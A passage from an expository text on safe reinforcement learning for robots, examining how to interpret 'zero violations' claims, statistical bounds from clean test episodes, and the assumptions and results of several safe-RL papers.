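A car that keeps this distance will not hit the one ahead as long as the assumed rates hold. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the last term becomes zero, and the car behind would have needed a gap of 81.5 metres. Larger margins cover more such cases, but they slow traffic and make other drivers more likely to cut in. At blind corners, a car following the model can make reasonable assumptions about hidden road users, such as a maximum speed, much as in OcclusionCBF.

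Like the weaker rule of Bouraine and colleagues, this makes zero violations feasible by changing what counts as a violation. An agent can have zero violations under such a rule and still be involved in accidents that hurt people.

### The assumptions compared

This table lists the premises of Remark 3 and one unstated premise, that the agent has no action that is safe regardless of the hidden facts.

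| Assumption | Premise removed | Guarantee that remains | Cost in task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer can list every possible transition and reading (shields) | Unknown environment; learning errors no longer affect safety | No violations with probability one, from a starting belief support that allows it | Detours, and missed goals in short episodes |
| The agent sees its state, has a short history and knows how its controls push | Partial view, and most of the unknown environment | The state stays in the safe region, if the controls are strong enough | Abrupt corrections near the edge |
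| Measurement errors have a known limit | Most of the partial view | No violations while some action meets the stricter condition | Lower speeds and wider margins |
| Hidden objects have a known top speed and a fallback exists | Lack of a common safe action | No collision with a hidden object, if the robot passes the check at every update | Early braking and detours |
| The agent knows a policy that keeps the limit with room to spare | Lack of a known safe policy | Average cost within a limit above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ | Many episodes under the old policy |
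| A mentor answers questions, and advice carries over to similar inputs | Part of the unknown environment | Nearly the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe | Frequent questions when inputs are complex |
| The rule forbids only accidents that the agent causes | None, since the definition of a violation changes | No accident that the agent causes, while others stay within the assumed limits | Longer gaps and slower driving |

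## How to read violation counts and safety guarantees in published results

"Zero violations" in an abstract can refer to a theorem with strong assumptions, a count from ten test episodes, or an average rounded to four decimal places. A reader can find out which by asking:

- Did the agent avoid violations during training, or only afterwards?
- Does the number describe an average, or does it cover every step of every episode?
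- What did the policy sense, and what did the violation detector sense? A simulator records every violation, but a detector on a real robot may miss some.
- What did the agent or its designer know in advance? It could be a list of transitions, a safe policy or an exact simulator.
- How many episodes does the count cover, and how many separately trained policies?
- How much of the task did the agent do? A parked robot can score zero.

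Two algorithms can swap places when they are ranked by violation-free episodes instead of average cost. Wagner and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive in circles without leaving a marked area. CPPO-PID ended with an average cost of 27 per episode and TRPO-Lagrangian with 18, but 91% of CPPO-PID's episodes were free of violations, compared with 81% of TRPO-Lagrangian's. If a single violation wrecks the car, CPPO-PID is safer despite its higher average cost.

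Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which counts the reward from any episode with a violation as zero. Together with the share of episodes without violations, it shows whether an agent avoided violations while doing its task or by doing nothing.

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose that a policy commits at least one violation in a share p of episodes. If episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

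p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean episodes, with no violations seen | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

A hundred episodes without a violation could come from a policy that never fails or from one that fails once in 35 episodes, so the upper bound on the violation rate should not be read as an estimate of it. To show a rate below one in a million episodes, a robot with ten-second episodes would have to run without a violation for 30 million seconds, or nearly a year of nonstop testing.

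A longer test can allow a few failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated four-legged robot breaks its speed limit in fewer than 5% of episodes. It takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, and 132 with three.

The n in the formula counts independent episodes, not steps. A hundred clean episodes of 1,000 steps each do not justify a bound of 3 in 100,000 per step, because all the steps in an episode share one layout. Missed violations also raise the bound. If the detector flags only half of the episodes that contain a violation, a hundred episodes with none flagged give an upper bound of about 6% per episode.

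A low violation count can be meaningless if the policy was selected for it. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each commit a violation in 10% of episodes, and tests each policy for ten episodes. Each policy has a 35% chance of finishing without a violation, so at least one of the 20 almost certainly will. If the team reports only that policy, it needs to test the policy again on new episodes.

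The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 1,000 daytime episodes without a violation, which gives a bound of 0.3%, and then does 5% of its work at night. The test puts no limit on its violation rate at night, so its overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. More daytime testing would reduce only the first term. Cao and Bansal's simulated car faced such a change in conditions when it entered a slippery zone missing from its training data. A software update also changes the conditions, because it produces a different policy whose episode count starts from zero.

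### Zero violations in training, with an exact simulator

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, present S-3PO, an algorithm meant to learn with no violations during training and to stay safe afterwards without a safety filter. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Sun and colleagues call this "learning without mistakes". During training, a monitor checks each action:

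1. The policy proposes an action, and the monitor runs it in a simulator to see which state would follow.
2. The monitor computes a danger index for that state from the distance to the nearest obstacle and how fast the distance is changing.
3. If the index is too high, the monitor replaces the action with the closest one that keeps the index within its limit.
4. The agent records how much worse the index would have been without the correction. Sun and colleagues call this difference the "imaginary cost", and training pushes it towards zero.

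The agent can learn from violations that the monitor prevents. If the imaginary cost is zero throughout a run, the monitor never intervened, so the same run without a monitor would also be safe. This proof requires the cost to be exactly zero at every step. Sun and colleagues leave for future work the case where it is zero only on average.

The monitor depends on strong assumptions. The designer doesn't need the equations of motion, but does need a simulator that predicts the result of every action exactly, and the real dynamics must contain no randomness. The robot must be able to produce any acceleration or turn within set limits, the time between decisions must be close to zero, and no more than one obstacle may be dangerously close at a time. An agent in an unknown environment has no exact simulator, so the result does not contradict Remark 3. The policy also has lidar that detects hazards,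 not just a front camera.

Even in simulation, the count was not always zero. These are six of the nine test settings, with results averaged over two training runs:

| Robot and obstacles | Average cost per step over all of training | Cost per episode at the end, with monitor | Cost per episode at the end, without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1710 |
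| Point, 8 pillars | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0147 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0313 |
| Ant (four legs), 1 hazard | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Walker (two legs), 1 hazard | 0.0025 | 0.2665 | 0.3437 |

Each step in contact with a pillar costs 1, and training lasted 6 million steps, so a rate of 0.0002 means roughly 1,200 steps of contact. A rate rounded to 0.0000 could still mean up to 300 steps. For hazards, the cost measures how far the robot has entered the hazard, so the rate can't be converted into a number of steps.

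The two-legged Walker is the clearest exception. Its cost per episode at the end of training was higher than the 0.2395 of an ordinary learner with no safety rule, although its average over all of training was only a third of the ordinary learner's. The monitor's assumptions may not hold for legged robots, which can't accelerate at will, or for a robot between several pillars. When Sun and colleagues combined the same monitor with an ordinary learner, the four-legged Ant averaged a cost of 0.0032 per step, so the monitor alone did not keep that robot safe.

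"Zero training violations" is therefore a fair description of the simpler wheeled-robot tests, to four decimal places. It does not describe all nine.

### "Nearly zero" from a camera

Huang and colleagues write that SafeDreamer was the first algorithm to reach "nearly zero-cost in final performance" on Safety-Gymnasium using only images. "Final" limits the claim to the trained policy, and "nearly" means that some violations remain. SafeDreamer also trains from scratch for every task, so its result on one task is no evidence about another.

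In *PIGDreamer*, a different team (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran SafeDreamer on three tasks from another benchmark, all with legged robots. SafeDreamer's average cost per episode was about 1 on both tasks with a four-legged robot, but 10.8 on the task with a humanoid.

PIGDreamer extends SafeDreamer with privileged information, which is data that the agent has only during training. The policy sees a single 64×64-pixel camera image. During training, the simulator also supplies privileged data such as hazard positions and the robot's velocity. A second world model learns from these data, and the network that estimates future costs uses both models. Training also pulls the camera model's latent state towards one that includes the privileged data. After training, only the camera model and the policy run. The wax filter used the same idea, since it learned from infrared images but ran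 without them.

For PIGDreamer, then, "camera only" describes what the robot senses when it acts. Its training requires a simulator or a robot with extra sensors.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also prove that the best achievable value is at least as high with access to the state as without it, and they conclude that privileged information yields better policies. However, the theorem's higher value belongs to an agent that knows the state when it acts. The experiments suggest that privileged training can help an agent make better use of its camera. At the blind junction, a robot that knows where the pallet is never has to crash, but no amount of privileged training would reduce the 10% crash rate of a robot that can't see it, because training can't add information to the camera image.

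The paper describes the result as "near-zero-cost performance". Its own tables give different costs for the same algorithm on the same tasks:

| Task | Compared with another way of imagining trajectories | Compared with a policy that imitates a privileged teacher | Compared with algorithms without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 0.73 | 1.31 | Not given |
| CarGoal1 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
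| RacecarGoal1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | Not given | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| PointButton1 | Not given | 2.01 | 12.5 |

The paper does not explain the differences. The cost limit was 2 per episode, and the algorithm stayed within it on nearly every task in the first two comparisons but exceeded it on three of four in the last.

Huang, Wang and colleagues evaluate each policy on ten episodes. Even ten episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of 26%. Small averages are also ambiguous. An average of 0.43 violations per episode could mean one violation in almost half the episodes, or 13 consecutive steps inside a hazard in one episode out of 30.

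On PointButton1, which has moving obstacles, the agent still did no better when it also had the privileged data while acting. This suggests that something other than the camera limited the agent on that task, though the data may have left out information it needed, such as where the obstacles would go next.

### Guarantees about averages

A theorem can also guarantee less than a reader expects. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that predicts a lower limit for the next safety value and becomes more cautious when its predictions fail. Its theorem guarantees that, in the long run, predictions fail on at most a chosen fraction α of steps. With α = 0.01 and 50 decisions a second, that allows one failure every two seconds on average. A failed prediction is not necessarily a violation, because the robot may still be well inside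 the safe region. But the safety value comes from a learned network, so that value can be wrong even when the prediction holds.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) limits violations for each policy the agent uses during training. If the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, total violations over T steps grow no faster than √T. As with the square-root bound of Xiong and colleagues, the average violation rate falls over time, but the total can keep growing without limit.

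*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the setting of Remark 3. It proves the first bounds that cover both lost reward and excess cost after a finite number of updates for an agent that has partial observations and does not know its environment's dynamics.

Their agent remembers only its last l actions and the readings around them, and treats this short history as the state. The algorithm adjusts the weight on cost after each update, much as Safe SLAC does. The theorem bounds how far the cost, averaged over all K policies, can exceed the limit. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√K, another accounts for errors in the estimated values, and a third accounts for what the short history leaves out.

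In this average, policies below the limit can offset policies above it. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that every policy stays within the limit, or that the last one does.

The error from the short history does not shrink with more data. To bound it, they assume that every new action and reading reduces the influence of the older history by a factor of at least 1 − κ. The resulting error in expected cost is at most

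δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step. Suppose κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. For l = 4, the bound is 12.5, which is useless because the total discounted cost can never exceed 10. Getting it below 0.1 takes l = 11. With five possible readings and four actions, there are then about 10¹⁵ possible histories, and the algorithm needs an entry for each.

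The assumption also excludes cases where an old observation stays important. For example, a warehouse robot that saw a pallet a minute ago and has received no information about it since still needs that memory just as much.

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of seven by seven squares. The robot must reach a goal and limit its time on unsafe squares, but it gets only one of five readings: safe, edge, near a hazard, unsafe or goal. One reading in ten is random. The limit on the expected discounted cost was 0.692, where a step on an unsafe square counts 1 at the start and about 0.35 ten steps later. After 10,000 updates, the averages were:

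| Past actions remembered | Reward | Expected cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

Longer memory improved both reward and safety, as the theory predicts, but even the best version exceeded its safety limit by about a third. These runs used exact values for the short-history model, so errors from limited data did not cause the excess. Training with a stricter limit than the real one improved safety but reduced reward.

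### Zero as the target, or a budget?

Zaccaria and colleagues set a positive limit, as most researchers do. Wagner and colleagues object to this when a violation is catastrophic. They accept positive limits for things that build up gradually, such as battery use, but argue that no number of serious collisions is acceptable and that any positive limit on them is therefore arbitrary.

Their main evidence is that the number of violations a learner needs in order to make progress depends on the task:

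| Tasks | Violation level needed for learning to progress |
|---|---|
| Hardest navigation tasks | About 17 |
| PointPush | About 10 |
| Speed-limit and circling tasks | Well below 1 |

The level also varies with the algorithm and the design of the neural network. Wagner and colleagues conclude that using a budget conflates the safety requirement with a training setting. The acceptable crash rate should not depend on the size of a network.

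Others use budgets because a limit of zero can stop a learner from learning if it makes progress only while it commits about 17 violations per episode. Wagner and colleagues describe how this happens. Many algorithms adjust the weight on safety by the difference between the cost and the limit. With a limit of zero, this difference is never negative, so the weight can rise but never fall, and the agent may end up avoiding the task. Other algorithms, such as CPO, respond to any violation by cutting cost as fast as possible. If a robot earns its reward in a room that also contains a hazard, the quickest way to cut cost may be to stop entering the room, and the robot then never learns to move around safely inside it.

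Some proofs also require a limit on violations that is above zero. Both the bounds of Zaccaria and colleagues and the guarantee for an agent that starts from a known safe policy require some policy to stay below the limit by a margin, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

To test the effect of a budget, Wagner and colleagues retrained four algorithms with a limit of 15. Each entry gives the safe reward and the share of clean episodes:

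| Task and algorithm | Limit of 0 | Limit of 15 | Wagner and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car circling, CPO | 0.96, 99% | 8.3, 54% | 7.5, 99% |
| Car circling, C-TRPO | 0.54, 97% | 11, 69% | 7.5, 99% |
| Point to goal, C-TRPO | −2.2, 88% | 1.2, 66% | 1.6, 68% |
| Swimmer speed limit, CPO | −3.8, 99% | 0.001, 0.1% | 48, 98% |

They say that on the easier tasks, including circling, the budget made the algorithms less safe without substantially improving their rewards. That is right for the swimmer, but on the circling task it is right for only two of the four algorithms. The other two, CPO and C-TRPO, earned about 9 and 20 times as much safe reward with the budget as without it, so a limit of zero had blocked their learning.

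Wagner and colleagues' own method avoids the problem in another way. It has no fixed budget, and each update has to achieve only 75% of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. On the circling task it was both safe and productive, so that task does not need a budget. On the harder goal task it did about as well as C-TRPO with a budget of 15, but still averaged a cost of 18 per episode despite aiming for zero.

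Separating the safety requirement from the violation budget used in training resolves much of the disagreement. Wagner and colleagues assume that violations during training hurt nobody, so their argument gives no reason to forbid a budget there if it helps the agent learn. A designer can train with any budget that works and then test the finished policy against a requirement of zero violations. Meeting a budget of 15 in training is not evidence that the policy meets that requirement.

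### Mistaking a reduction for safety

Many papers report how much safer a new method is than an older one, as Zhan and colleagues do with cost regret. If the older method has 50 violations per episode and the new one has a fifth as many, the new one still has 10.

In PIGDreamer's comparison with four algorithms without a world model, its average cost was 6.0, while theirs ranged from 24.9 to 38.8. That is a large improvement, but six violations per episode would still be unacceptable if each were a collision with a person.

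The comparison is also uneven because PIGDreamer trained with a limit of 2 and the others with a limit of 25, as Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The algorithm that averaged 24.9 stayed within its limit, and its score does not show how safe it could have been with a stricter one.

### Blaming the algorithm for a limit it cannot beat

A good algorithm can still have a violation count above zero. For the robot with a five-ray depth sensor, at least 21% of runs must end in a collision, so a policy that collides in 22% of runs is close to the best possible. A different learning algorithm could lower that rate by at most one percentage point, while a better sensor could lower it much further.

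Unreliable motors can also set a floor on violations, as the toy car's unreliable brakes did. In the grid that Zaccaria and colleagues used, the robot moves in a random direction 30% of the time, so even a policy given the robot's exact position can't guarantee zero violations.

Even when zero violations is infeasible, some violations may still be avoidable. Zaccaria and colleagues also ran a planner that knows the dynamics and uses the whole history of readings. It kept the expected cost at 0.684, within the limit, and earned slightly more reward than their best learned policies. The learned policies' excess cost therefore came from their short memory and their training, not from the readings. Zhan and colleagues did not run such a planner for their camera tasks.
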